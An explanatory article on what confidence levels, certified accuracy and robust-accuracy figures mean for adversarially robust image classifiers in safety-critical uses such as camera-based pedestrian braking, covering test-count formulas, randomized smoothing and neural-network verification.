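# Confidence levels required of adversarially robust classifiers before safety-critical deployment

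## What does it mean to be confident in a robust classifier?

A classifier is a program that sorts its input into one of a fixed set of categories, such as "healthy" or "diseased" for an X-ray, or "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian" for a camera image. Most current image classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples instead of following rules written by an engineer. A classifier is safety-critical when a wrong answer can get somebody hurt. It is robust when its answer stays right even if something disturbs the input. The disturbance may be accidental, like glare or rain on the lens, or an attacker may cause it deliberately. Robustness against an attacker is called adversarial robustness.

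The people who build, test and approve safety-critical classifiers usually talk about "confidence" when they judge whether one is robust enough to deploy, but they use that word for at least four different quantities.

In a car whose emergency brake depends on a camera, a classifier processes the camera image when the radar detects an object on a collision course, and the car brakes hard if the output is "pedestrian". Automatic emergency braking is standard on almost all light vehicles in the United States, according to *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, a November 2026 press release from NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues built SMIRK, a pedestrian brake of this kind for a driving simulator, and published its safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). A safety case is a structured argument,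 with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. SMIRK's classifier is used when the radar indicates a collision less than four seconds away, and it can go wrong in two ways. It can miss a pedestrian, which may be fatal, though the driver can still brake. It can also trigger braking for a "ghost", which may be fatal too, and the driver can do almost nothing about it.

### Altered inputs

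Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to an image that would flip a network's answer. They found one for every sample they tried, usually too small for a person to notice, and called the altered images adversarial examples. In tests on handwritten digits, a network still classified about half the images correctly under random noise so heavy that the digits were hardly readable, but it classified none correctly under deliberately chosen changes roughly one-sixteenth as large.

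*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an arithmetic explanation of why small changes can do so much more damage than large ones. Suppose a classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If every pixel changes by a tiny amount ε, upward where the weight is positive and downward where it is negative, every change pushes the total in the same direction, whereas random changes mostly cancel. With n pixels and weights of average size m, the total moves by ε × m × n. SMIRK's camera delivers 752 × 480 pixels, so n is about 361,000, and a change invisible in any one pixel can add up to a large one in the total. Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but the paper argues that they are close enough to linear for the same method to work, and the fast attack it built on this idea fooled a wide variety of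 models.

No classifier can withstand every alteration (an attacker could paint over the lens), so a robustness claim needs a threat model, the stated set of alterations it covers. For the brake, the threat model might allow each pixel to change by at most 8 steps on the 256-step brightness scale. This limit is called the radius. The brake's classifier is robust at a given image if it classifies every image within the radius correctly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the radius and the measure of distance as part of the robustness specification. A claim about 8 steps per pixel therefore does not guarantee robustness to changes of 16 steps, or to a sticker that completely changes a few hundred pixels.

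Limits on pixel changes are mathematically convenient but not very realistic. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) acknowledges this but argues that a classifier that fails under them will almost certainly fail under realistic threat models too. Attackers can use other methods against cars. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) hid pedestrians from detectors with printable patterns. In the simulations of *AD²* (2026), tampering with only some of the camera frames significantly degraded state-of-the-art driving systems.

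### Four things called confidence

A classifier attaches a score between 0 and 1 to its answer, and engineers often call this score its confidence. SMIRK counts an object as a pedestrian when the score reaches 0.448. Borg and colleagues picked that threshold on 27,843 validation images to keep false alarms to about one per thousand images. A score of 0.448 does not mean there is a 44.8% probability that a person is there.

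On altered inputs, the score can be high even when the classifier is wrong. In experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, one digit network got 89.4% of the altered images wrong, with an average score of 97.6%. After they trained a network on adversarial examples, the error rate fell to 17.9%, but the average score on the remaining errors was still 81.4%. So the brake's classifier can return "no pedestrian" with a score of 0.98 while a pedestrian stands in the road.

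**The failure probability, q,** is the chance that the classifier fails on one use, so someone has to define "one use". Borg and colleagues allowed SMIRK to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, measured on single images. The camera takes ten images a second, so one missed image delays detection by a tenth of a second. They also required that, in 99% of five-image sequences, no pedestrian be missed in more than one image. For braking, the natural unit is one encounter with a pedestrian, and a failure is an encounter in which the car does not brake in time. *AdROD* (2026) applies the same logic to stop signs carrying adversarial patches, and records whether a simulated car stops before the line, on or just past it, or not at all. One of its defences waited for several frames before reacting, which used up braking distance at high speed, so a car can stop too late even when the classifier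 recovers the right answer.

Developers can't observe q directly, so they run tests and use a statistical procedure to turn the results into a claim such as "q is below 1 in 1,000". The **confidence level**, 1 − α, is how often that procedure gives a true claim, and α is the allowed rate of false ones. A terrible brake can still come with a high confidence level. After 44 tests without a failure, a developer can state with 99% confidence that the brake fails in fewer than one encounter in ten. But if a brake fails only once in a million encounters and has passed just 100 tests, those tests support the claim "below 1 in 1,000" at a confidence level of just under 10%.

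**Confidence can mean an assessor's belief in the safety case.** The person who signs off on the car must judge more than test results, including whether the tests resembled real roads and whether anyone checked that the car on sale runs the software that passed. *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) describes how British nuclear regulators require the operator to show "production excellence" and add independent confidence-building measures, including statistical testing. An assessor can therefore accept that a 99% figure was calculated correctly and still have little belief in the system. That belief should also extend only to the conditions the safety case covers. SMIRK's safety case covers clear days on rural roads with at most one pedestrian and no other traffic, and it excludes deliberate attacks. Even an assessor who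 finds it wholly convincing can't use it to judge how the same brake performs at night or under attack.

### What a clean test record supports

Of the four, only the confidence level has a formula. *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* (Ladkin, 2015) explains it with an urn of white and black balls. Each ball represents an encounter, white if the brake works and black if it fails, and the share of black balls is q. A tester draws a ball, notes its colour, puts it back and stirs. The chance of drawing white once is 1 − q, so the chance of drawing N whites in a row is (1 − q)^N.

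Suppose q were 1 in 100. Then 300 tests would all pass with probability 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. A tester who sees 300 passes can therefore reason that either q is smaller than 1 in 100 or something has happened that happens less than one time in twenty. The general rule is to fix α in advance and reject every q for which (1 − q)^N is below α. The largest q that survives is 1 − α^(1/N). Bishop and Povyakalo also give the simpler ln(1/α)/N, which comes out slightly larger and so errs on the safe side. Turned around, it gives the number of failure-free tests that a target needs:

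N ≈ ln(1/α) / q

For a target of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, α is 0.05, ln(20) is about 3.0, and N is about 3,000. At 99%, ln(100) is about 4.6 and N is about 4,600. The safety standard IEC 61508 contains a table of such numbers. The formula was also used for the computerised protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. Before the station could rely on the system, the final version went through 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim of 1 failure in 1,000 at 99% confidence.

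| Target q | Tests at 95% | Tests at 99% | Tests at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 | 690 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 6,900 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 69,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.6 million | 6.9 million |

In this table, the number of tests N depends much more strongly on the target q than on the confidence level. Lowering q tenfold requires ten times as many tests, because N is inversely proportional to q. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% requires only about 50% more tests, because α enters through a logarithm, and even 99.9% requires only 2.3 times as many as 95%. A developer who advertises "99.9% confidence" without stating q has therefore revealed very little.

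The 95% confidence level limits how often a classifier with q of 1 in 1,000 or higher will pass the tests. It is not the probability that this particular brake has q below 1 in 1,000. If every classifier a laboratory tests has a q of 1 in 500, about one in 400 will still get through 3,000 tests without a failure, and every resulting claim of "below 1 in 1,000" will be false. Calculating the probability that a given classifier is good also requires a judgement of how likely the various values of q were before the tests began.

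The Clopper–Pearson interval extends the same reasoning to cases where some tests fail. If k of N tests fail, the tester rejects every candidate q for which the probability of k or fewer failures is below α. The largest q not rejected is the upper bound, and with k = 0 it equals the bound above. (The full interval also has a lower end, found in the same way from the probability of k or more failures, with α split between the two ends.) One failure raises the number of tests needed to claim "1 in 1,000 at 95%" from 3,000 to about 4,700, and two failures raise it to about 6,300. Statisticians call the method exact because its claims are true at least as often as the stated level. The actual rate is often higher, so the interval tends to be wider than necessary.

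The number of tests has to be fixed beforehand. If a team plans 3,000 tests, sees one failure, and continues to 4,700 in the hope of seeing no more, it has given itself two chances to pass. A classifier with q at exactly 1 in 1,000 would then pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Nuclear practice is stricter, in that engineers correct the software after a failure and test it again from scratch.

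### The operational profile

A trained classifier normally gives the same answer every time it gets the same image, so the randomness in q comes from which images it meets on the road. The value of q is the chance that an encounter produces an image the classifier gets wrong. That chance depends on the operational profile, the distribution of inputs the system will meet in use. Ladkin disagrees with an expert who held that the formula works only when all inputs are equally likely. The formula works for any distribution, but the bound applies only to the distribution the tests were drawn from.

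Suppose the brake fails in 1 of 10,000 encounters by day and 1 of 50 at night, and the developer tests only by day. The brake has about a 74% chance of passing 3,000 tests without a failure, which would support a claim of "below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence". That claim is true of daytime driving, but for a driver who has a fifth of these encounters at night, the same classifier has a q of about 1 in 245. This is a practical concern. In the same press release, NHTSA proposed delaying its stricter braking rule, which includes pedestrian tests, from 2029 to 2031 for major manufacturers, after preliminary tests of 2025 models showed that current systems struggle to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light.

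The tests must also be independent. SMIRK's camera takes 3,000 images in five minutes, but if they all show one pedestrian in one coat, they amount to far fewer than 3,000 independent tests. And the tester must notice every failure. That is fairly easy in a nuclear plant, where every simulated emergency should end in a shutdown. It is much harder when "failure" means that some alteration within the radius would change the classifier's answer, because a tester who looks for such an alteration and finds none may have missed one.

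An attacker chooses inputs rather than drawing them from the operational profile. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image hardly ever finds, so a braking system could pass thousands of tests drawn from that profile and still contain every one of those pockets.

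## What does a reported robustness figure claim?

Researchers who study attacks usually report the share of a fixed set of test images that the classifier still gets right under every alteration within a stated radius. This share is not a failure probability. A typical result reads "60% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 with 99.9% confidence". Here, 60% is the share of test images, 0.5 is the limit on the size of the alterations, and 99.9% is the statistical confidence in each certificate.

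*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reports 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, with 99.9% confidence, on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The 49% is the share of test images for which the classifier names the right category and a mathematical argument shows that no alteration within the radius can change its answer.

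The 0.5 is an ℓ2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in brightness values, with each value scaled to run from 0 to 1. Within a radius of 0.5, an attacker can change one value by 127 of its 255 steps, or a thousand values by 4 steps each. The limit of 8 steps per pixel for the brake's camera uses a different measure, ℓ∞, which is the largest change to any single value. Radii in the two measures are not comparable by size. ImageNet researchers often use an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, or about 0.016. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has about 150,000 brightness values (three colours per pixel), and changing all of them by 4 steps produces an ℓ2 distance of 6.1, twelve times the 0.5 that the certificate covers.

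The 99.9% is a confidence level, 1 − α, and it applies to one image at a time. To certify an image, Cohen and colleagues classify 100,000 copies of it with random noise added and calculate a radius from the predictions. The sampled noise can by chance make that radius too large, and setting α = 0.001 limits the probability of this to 0.1%. Certificates that involve no sampling don't need a confidence level, but Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) note in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* that such methods scale poorly to large networks.

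None of the three numbers is q, the chance of a failure in use. A certified accuracy of 60% does not mean that a car's automatic brake will miss 40% of pedestrians. In the ImageNet example, the classifier got 33% of the images wrong with no attacker present, and got another 18% right but without a certificate at radius 0.5. Some of that 18% may well be robust. When Cohen and colleagues attacked certified images beyond their certified radius, they succeeded 17% of the time at 1.5 times the radius and 53% at twice the radius. To estimate q from such figures, a developer would have to know how often attacks occur and what attackers can alter, how closely the test images resemble what the car's camera records on the road, and how many single-image errors it takes to stop the car from braking.

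### Robust accuracy depends on the attack

Most published figures are for robust accuracy, which involves no proof. The tester attacks every test image and counts it as robust if the attack finds no alteration that makes the classifier wrong. A better attack might have found one, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the share of those images that are robust. Certified accuracy is a lower bound, because a method may fail to prove that a robust image is robust.

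The certified figure and the figure measured under attack give lower and upper bounds on a network's true robust accuracy. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, lists a small network tested on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour pictures in ten categories with 10,000 test images. At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, its developers proved 32.24% of the test images safe, and the network still classified 32.64% correctly under attack, so only 40 images are in doubt. But the network classifies just 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, and RobustBench lists no certified figure for the far more accurate networks at the top of the leaderboard.

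RobustBench tests its entries with AutoAttack, a package that Croce and Hein released in 2020. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its four attacks. Two repeatedly adjust the pixels in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, and each measures error differently. The third searches for the smallest change to the image that changes the classifier's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random square-shaped changes and uses only the classifier's outputs. An image counts as robustly classified only if the classifier still labels it correctly under all four attacks. The settings are fixed, so developers can't inflate their own model's score by tuning the attack badly.

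AutoAttack also does not adapt to unusual defences, because its settings are fixed. RobustBench therefore invites stronger attacks and publishes a second column, "best known robust accuracy". One network's accuracy fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers added altered images made for the older network it was based on. Another's fell from 18.50% to 7.40%, mostly because testers ran Square Attack with 30 fresh starts.

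MeanSparse, an add-on that suppresses small variations inside a trained network, is a more instructive case because the corrections are small. It raised the robust accuracy of three leading networks under AutoAttack. Testers then replaced the add-on with a smooth approximation when calculating how to change the pixels, and all three scores dropped by two to three percentage points, slightly below the same networks' scores without the add-on. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) ranks 186 RobustBench models by AutoAttack alone, which puts a MeanSparse network first on CIFAR-10 with 75.28% robust accuracy. RobustBench ranks that network second, at 73.10%.

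### The leading figures in late 2026

| Dataset | Radius | Leading robust accuracy | Same network, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% |

The ℓ∞ figures for CIFAR-10 and for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories, are the best known values on RobustBench. The other two are AutoAttack results that Bunzel collected in July 2026. Both are for MeanSparse networks, so they are probably a little high. The newest model in that collection dates from 2024, and the collection omits *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), which reports 71.0% on ImageNet under AutoAttack, also for ℓ∞ changes.

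The last column matters for safety even when nobody attacks. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers get 99.5% of unaltered images right, so the most robust network makes about twelve times as many mistakes on them. "Robust" sometimes refers only to accidental disturbances. RobustBench has a separate leaderboard for corruptions such as blur and fog, where the leaders reach 92.78%, but it tests fixed disturbances and doesn't search for the worst case.

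Certified accuracy is usually lower and falls quickly as the radius grows. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% at ℓ2 radius 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0. Researchers have since improved on this, largely by cleaning the noisy copies with an image-generating model before classifying them. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) reports new records on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, including 92.0% on MNIST at radius 1.25. Sun and colleagues report gains over comparable methods on ImageNet of 8.6% at radius 0.5 and 17.1% at 1.0. These gains are relative, so an 8.6% gain on a certified accuracy of 60% would bring it to about 65%, not 68.6%.

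### Sampling error

Another set of images from the same source would give a slightly different percentage. For an accuracy p measured on n images, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). At 70% accuracy, that is ±0.9 points for 10,000 images and ±4 points for 500.

Certificates are slow to compute, so they are often tested on few images. Cohen and colleagues certified all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, but only 500 from ImageNet, where each certificate took 110 seconds. With a sample that small, their ImageNet figure of 49% could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 53%. Attack results can also come from small samples. The ImageNet figures in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) are based on 1,000 randomly chosen images, which gives a margin of error of about ±3 points.

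Comparisons between two classifiers are more precise than these margins suggest, as long as both are tested on the same images. The top two CIFAR-10 networks are 0.61 points apart, which is less than the ±0.9 on either figure. But only the images on which they disagree affect the gap. If they disagreed on 500 of the 10,000, the margin on the gap would be about ±0.44 points, and the lead would probably be real. Both kinds of margin describe what would happen with more images from CIFAR-10 and don't account for the operational profile, such as the images a car would encounter on the road.

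### Many certificates at once

An α of 0.001 is the allowed error rate for each certificate, so over 10,000 certificates a developer should expect up to ten false ones. If errors occur at that maximum rate, the chance that all 10,000 are true is about 1 in 22,000.

The union bound is the simplest way to get 99.9% confidence that all 10,000 certificates are true. The chance that at least one is false is at most the sum of the separate chances, so each certificate needs an α of 0.001/10,000, or one in ten million. Getting the same maximum radius then takes only about 2.3 times as many noisy copies, 233,000 instead of 100,000, because α again enters through a logarithm. Alternatively, the developer can keep the 100,000 copies and accept smaller radii. At the noise level Cohen and colleagues used for the 49% figure, the largest certifiable radius would shrink from about 0.95 to 0.90.

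Sun and colleagues apply the union bound within a single certificate. Their method first certifies the choice of noise level for an image and then certifies the classification, so they give each step half of α. The bound holds even if the two errors tend to occur together.

A claim about the percentage alone needs much less. If the noise is independent for each image, there is a better than 99.9% chance that at most 21 of the 10,000 certificates are false. A developer could subtract 0.21 points from 60% and claim a true certified accuracy of at least 59.79% on those images. Cohen and colleagues skip this correction because it is negligible when α is small, so they call their figures "approximate" certified accuracy. That is reasonable for a benchmark score but less reassuring for someone who relies on a particular certificate, because the false ones can't be identified. A brake that certified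 all ten camera images per second could issue up to 36 false certificates an hour, though each would matter only if an attacker exploited that image.

### The same recipe, trained twice

A neural network's initial weights and the order of its training images are random. A number called the seed fixes both, and most papers report results for one seed. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, tested how much the seed matters. They trained ten small networks to classify MNIST digits and ten to detect frost in photographs of the Martian surface, varying only the seed within each group. Training stopped once accuracy reached 99.4% for digits and 84% for frost. They then gave a leading verification program five minutes per image to prove robustness on the first 100 test images, at several ℓ∞ radii.

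The digit networks were almost identical in ordinary accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points. At a radius of 0.007 their certified accuracy averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points, and the gap between the best and worst network reached 83 points. For the frost networks the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 11.8 points, depending on the radius. Le and Cao compared this variation with the gains in certified robustness reported in 11 papers. The largest gains ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 points, and none of the papers included a confidence interval.

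The digit result is too large to explain away, but the frost result is weaker. With only 100 images, ten networks that were equally robust on average could still show a standard deviation of up to about 5 points, which is close to what Le and Cao found at most radii. An image also counts as uncertified if the program runs out of time, so some of the spread may reflect how easy a network is to verify. More importantly, they used ordinary training, with nothing in it to encourage robustness, while the papers they criticise train for robustness. Those methods may well vary less. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), four networks trained against attacks on CIFAR-10 reached 50.45% under AutoAttack with a standard deviation of only 0.20 points. Without a safeguard that the paper introduces, however, the same training method collapses in half its runs.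 (These are attack results, so they don't settle how much certified accuracy varies.)

A developer might respond by training ten networks and deploying the best. Each certificate would still be valid, because it applies to one network and one image, but the chosen network's percentage would be too optimistic as a forecast for new images. Le and Cao split their 100 images in half and checked whether the networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. The correlation between halves was at least 0.97 for digits but fell as low as 0.31 for frost. The developer should therefore measure the chosen network again on images that weren't used to choose it, and repeat the measurement after every retraining.

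### High scores and certified scores

A score near 1 is not evidence of robustness. Suppose a classifier adds up weighted pixel values to a total t, answers "pedestrian" when t is above zero, and turns t into a score with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−t)). An image with t = 2 gets a score of 0.88. Multiplying all the weights by ten raises t to 20 and the score to 0.999999998, but the sign of t stays the same for every image, so the same alterations flip the answer. An attacker who can push t past zero can often push it further, and then the wrong answer gets a high score too.

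The share of noisy copies that receive the same answer carries information about distance. With noise of standard deviation 0.25, a classifier that gives the same answer for at least 98% of the copies has a certified ℓ2 radius of about 0.51.

It is also possible to certify a score. Cohen and colleagues cite a more general theorem that covers any score between 0 and 1, provided the system averages it over noisy copies of the image. If the average is s and the noise has standard deviation σ, then an alteration of ℓ2 size r can't push the average below

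Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) − r/σ)

or above the same expression with a plus sign. Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. Take σ = 0.5 and r = 0.5. A pedestrian with an average score of 0.95 keeps a score of at least 0.74 under every alteration within the radius, and an empty road with a score of 0.05 never rises above 0.26. If SMIRK used such averages, both images would stay on the right side of its threshold of 0.448, so the attacker could neither hide the pedestrian nor create a ghost.

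An ordinary certificate guarantees only the answer, while a certified score also lets engineers move the threshold later, or add a rule such as "warn the driver below 0.7", and still know what an attacker within the radius can do. The guarantee again comes with an α, because the system estimates the average from a finite number of noisy copies. To turn a guaranteed score into a probability that a pedestrian is there, the developer still has to compare scores with correct answers on images from the operational profile.

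## How is robustness certified around a single input?

A certificate for one image must cover every alteration within its radius, and there are too many to check one by one. If each brightness value can change by up to 8 steps in either direction, it has 17 possible settings, so even a grey image of ten pixels has about two trillion altered versions. Developers therefore either classify many randomly altered copies of the image and draw a statistical conclusion about the rest, or track the whole set of alterations through the network's calculations at once.

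### Voting under noise

Cohen and colleagues obtained their ImageNet certificates with randomized smoothing, which wraps a new "smoothed" classifier around an existing one. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of the image and adds Gaussian noise to each, shifting every brightness value by an independent random amount from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The original classifier labels each copy, and the smoothed classifier returns the most common label. The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, and the original may remain as easy to fool as before.

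Write p for the probability that the original classifier labels a noisy copy "pedestrian". An attacker who alters the image by an ℓ2 distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. If the cloud is much wider than r, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, and the vote can't change much. To find out how much it can change at worst, Cohen and colleagues looked for the original classifier that would lose the most votes for a given p. It turns out to be a very simple one, which divides the space of images with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move and labels everything on the image's side "pedestrian". For the vote share to equal p, this boundary must lie at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from the image, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution Φ. After the attacker's move the share is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is smaller than

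R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

No other classifier with the same vote share p can lose more votes, so the radius R is safe for all of them. A vote share of 84% gives a radius of σ, 97.7% gives 2σ and 99.87% gives 3σ. The formula combines all the other labels into one, so p has to be above one half.

Two earlier groups had proved smaller radii for the same construction. The radius in the 2019 theorem is the largest possible given p, because for any larger radius the majority vote would flip for some classifier with the same p. The theorem assumes nothing about the original classifier's internal structure, so the classifier can be a network of any size.

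Since p is unknown, a developer has to estimate it. The procedure runs as follows.

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and note the most common label.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get that label.
3. Turn the count into a lower bound on p at confidence level 1 − α, using the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

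Step 2 needs new copies because a label may lead in a small sample partly by luck, and counting the same votes again would bias the bound upward. If step 1 picks the wrong label, its count in step 2 will almost always be too low and the procedure will abstain, leaving the developer with no certificate rather than a false one.

More noise gives a larger radius for the same vote share, but it also makes the images harder to recognise, even for a network trained on noisy images. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifier's accuracy on unaltered images fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1.

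### What 100,000 votes can prove

The certified radius is largest when all N copies get the same label. The lower bound on p is then α^(1/N), by the same arithmetic as for a clean test record. With 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, the bound is 0.99993 and the radius is 3.81σ, which Cohen and colleagues round to 4σ.

| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Radius at α = 0.001 | Radius at α = one in a billion |
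|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 2.04σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 2.87σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 3.53σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 4.10σ |

With 100,000 copies, a developer can make α a million times smaller without classifying more copies, and the radius shrinks by only 7% if every copy gets the same label. The loss is also small when the vote is split. If 99,000 copies get the winning label, the radius is 2.29σ at α = 0.001 and 2.26σ at one in a billion.

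High confidence about one input is therefore easy to obtain. The α of a certificate covers only the draw of noise for that one image, and it would be just as small for a classifier that gets half of all images wrong. A certificate's "99.9999999% confidence" is thus unrelated to the requirement of no more than one dangerous failure in a billion hours.

Increasing the certified radius takes far more copies by comparison. In the table, each tenfold increase in the number of copies adds only between 0.54σ and 0.83σ to the radius, even though every vote agrees. A classifier that gave the same answer everywhere would be robust at any distance, but it would still be certified only up to these radii.

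Giving an answer without a certificate takes far fewer copies. With 100 copies, an ImageNet prediction took Cohen and colleagues 0.15 seconds, which is still longer than the 0.1 seconds between images from SMIRK's camera. With fewer copies, the system also declines to answer, or abstains, more often. At α = 0.001, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker who alters the image by slightly less than R may bring the vote close to a tie, so that the system abstains most of the time. The certificate rules out a wrong majority under exact probabilities, but it doesn't guarantee that a finite vote will produce an answer. A car must either brake or not brake, so its engineers have to choose which it does when the system abstains, and then count the cases in which that choice is wrong.

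### Stopping early and tightening the bound

The usual 100,000 copies are a convention. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) points out that ten copies may be enough to see that an image won't get the required radius, making the other 99,990 unnecessary. In other cases 100,000 are too few, and the developer can't simply add more, because checking the first result has already used up the allowed error probability, α.

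Voráček replaces the single bound with a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that are all true at once with probability at least 1 − α. One version updates the bound after 2, 4, 8, 16 copies and so on, and gives the kth update an error allowance of α/(k(k + 1)). These allowances (α/2, α/6, α/12 and so on) add up to α, so by the union bound the developer may stop at any point. The certified radius is slightly smaller as a result. After 131,072 unanimous votes, the 17th update gives a radius of 3.73σ, against 3.88σ for a developer who had committed to that number in advance. For images whose radius is far from the required one, stopping early can save a very large number of copies.

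The Clopper–Pearson bound is also more cautious than necessary. With 100 copies and α = 0.001, it is always true when p is above 0.93, although it only needs to be true 99.9% of the time. Voráček removes the excess caution by shifting the bound with a random number w between 0 and 1. For a unanimous vote the bound becomes (α/w)^(1/N), so w = 0.5 raises the radius at 100,000 copies from 3.81σ to 3.84σ. The randomized bound is statistically optimal, but it would look odd in a safety case because if w falls below α, the bound rises to 1 and the radius becomes infinite, which is false for any classifier that ever changes its answer. The stated error rate remains correct, since this happens only once in a thousand draws, but an engineer would still want to cap the radius.

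Treating the other labels separately, rather than as one rival, brings a larger gain. If "pedestrian" gets 45% of the votes and no other label gets more than 10%, the formula R = σΦ⁻¹(p) gives no certified radius, but the theorem's two-label form, R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)), where p₂ is the probability of the runner-up, gives a radius of 0.58σ. The developer then also has to bound p₂ from above, and any of the other labels could be the runner-up. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, argue that this requires dividing α by the number of labels, which is 1,000 on ImageNet. According to them, earlier papers, including Voráček's, divided it only by two, so the true rate of false certificates could be higher than the stated one. (The one-rival radius, which Voráček uses for the main results, doesn't have this problem.) Delattre and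 colleagues recover most of the radius lost to the larger division by putting the unlikely labels into one group and dividing α by the number of groups.

### Pushing bounds through a network

The deterministic route involves no sampling and therefore no α. A tiny network is enough to show how it works. It takes two brightness values, a and b, and has two neurons. Like most neurons in image classifiers, each computes a weighted sum and replaces it with zero if it is negative, an operation called ReLU:

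u = ReLU(a + b)
v = ReLU(a − b)
t = u − v − 0.45

The classifier outputs "pedestrian" when t is above zero. For an image with a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, u is 1.0, v is 0.2 and t is 0.35. If the threat model lets an attacker change a and b by up to 0.1 each, a can lie between 0.5 and 0.7 and b between 0.3 and 0.5.

Interval bound propagation passes these ranges through the network one layer at a time. The sum a + b lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and so does u. The difference a − b lies between 0 and 0.4, and so does v. The resulting lower bound on t is 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.45 = −0.05. This is below zero, so the proof fails.

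The image is still robust. The value −0.05 combines the smallest u, which requires a = 0.5, with the largest v, which requires a = 0.7, and no single image can have both values of a. Interval bounds don't track such dependencies between neurons, and in a deep network the bounds get looser with each layer.

Branch and bound recovers the lost precision by splitting the problem. If a lies between 0.5 and 0.6, u is at least 0.8 and v is at most 0.3, so t is at least 0.05. If a lies between 0.6 and 0.7, u is at least 0.9 and v is at most 0.4, so t is again at least 0.05. The two cases cover every allowed alteration, which completes the proof.

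Modern verifiers carry formulas through the network instead of only numerical ranges. In this example a − b is never negative, so v = a − b and u − v simplifies to 2b. Then t = 2b − 0.45, which is at least 0.15, and the proof needs no splitting. The problem is harder when the sum inside a neuron can be either positive or negative, because the verifier must then either enclose the bend of the ReLU between two straight lines, which makes the bounds somewhat loose again, or treat "on" and "off" as separate cases. With k such neurons there are up to 2^k combinations, so a good verifier has to rule out large groups of them at once.

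A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, cite a 2017 proof by Guy Katz and colleagues that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A fast method that worked for every such network would also solve many other problems that have no known fast method, such as deciding whether a logical formula can be made true. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe 100 test networks that encode such formulas, where an input with the forbidden output exists exactly when the formula can be made true. NP-completeness concerns the hardest networks anyone could construct. It doesn't settle how long those must take to verify, and a particular trained network may be easy.

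### From ACAS Xu to image classifiers

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, gave the field its best-known test. Its neural-network version consists of 45 networks with 300 neurons each. They turn five measurements of an encounter into one of five turn advisories. In 2017 Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties that the advisories should have. As Ladner and colleagues recount, checking one property on one network originally took anything from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. At VNN-COMP 2026 the limit was 116 seconds. Three tools settled all 186 cases, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples, so the networks do violate some of the properties. (Better hardware also accounts for part of the speed-up.)

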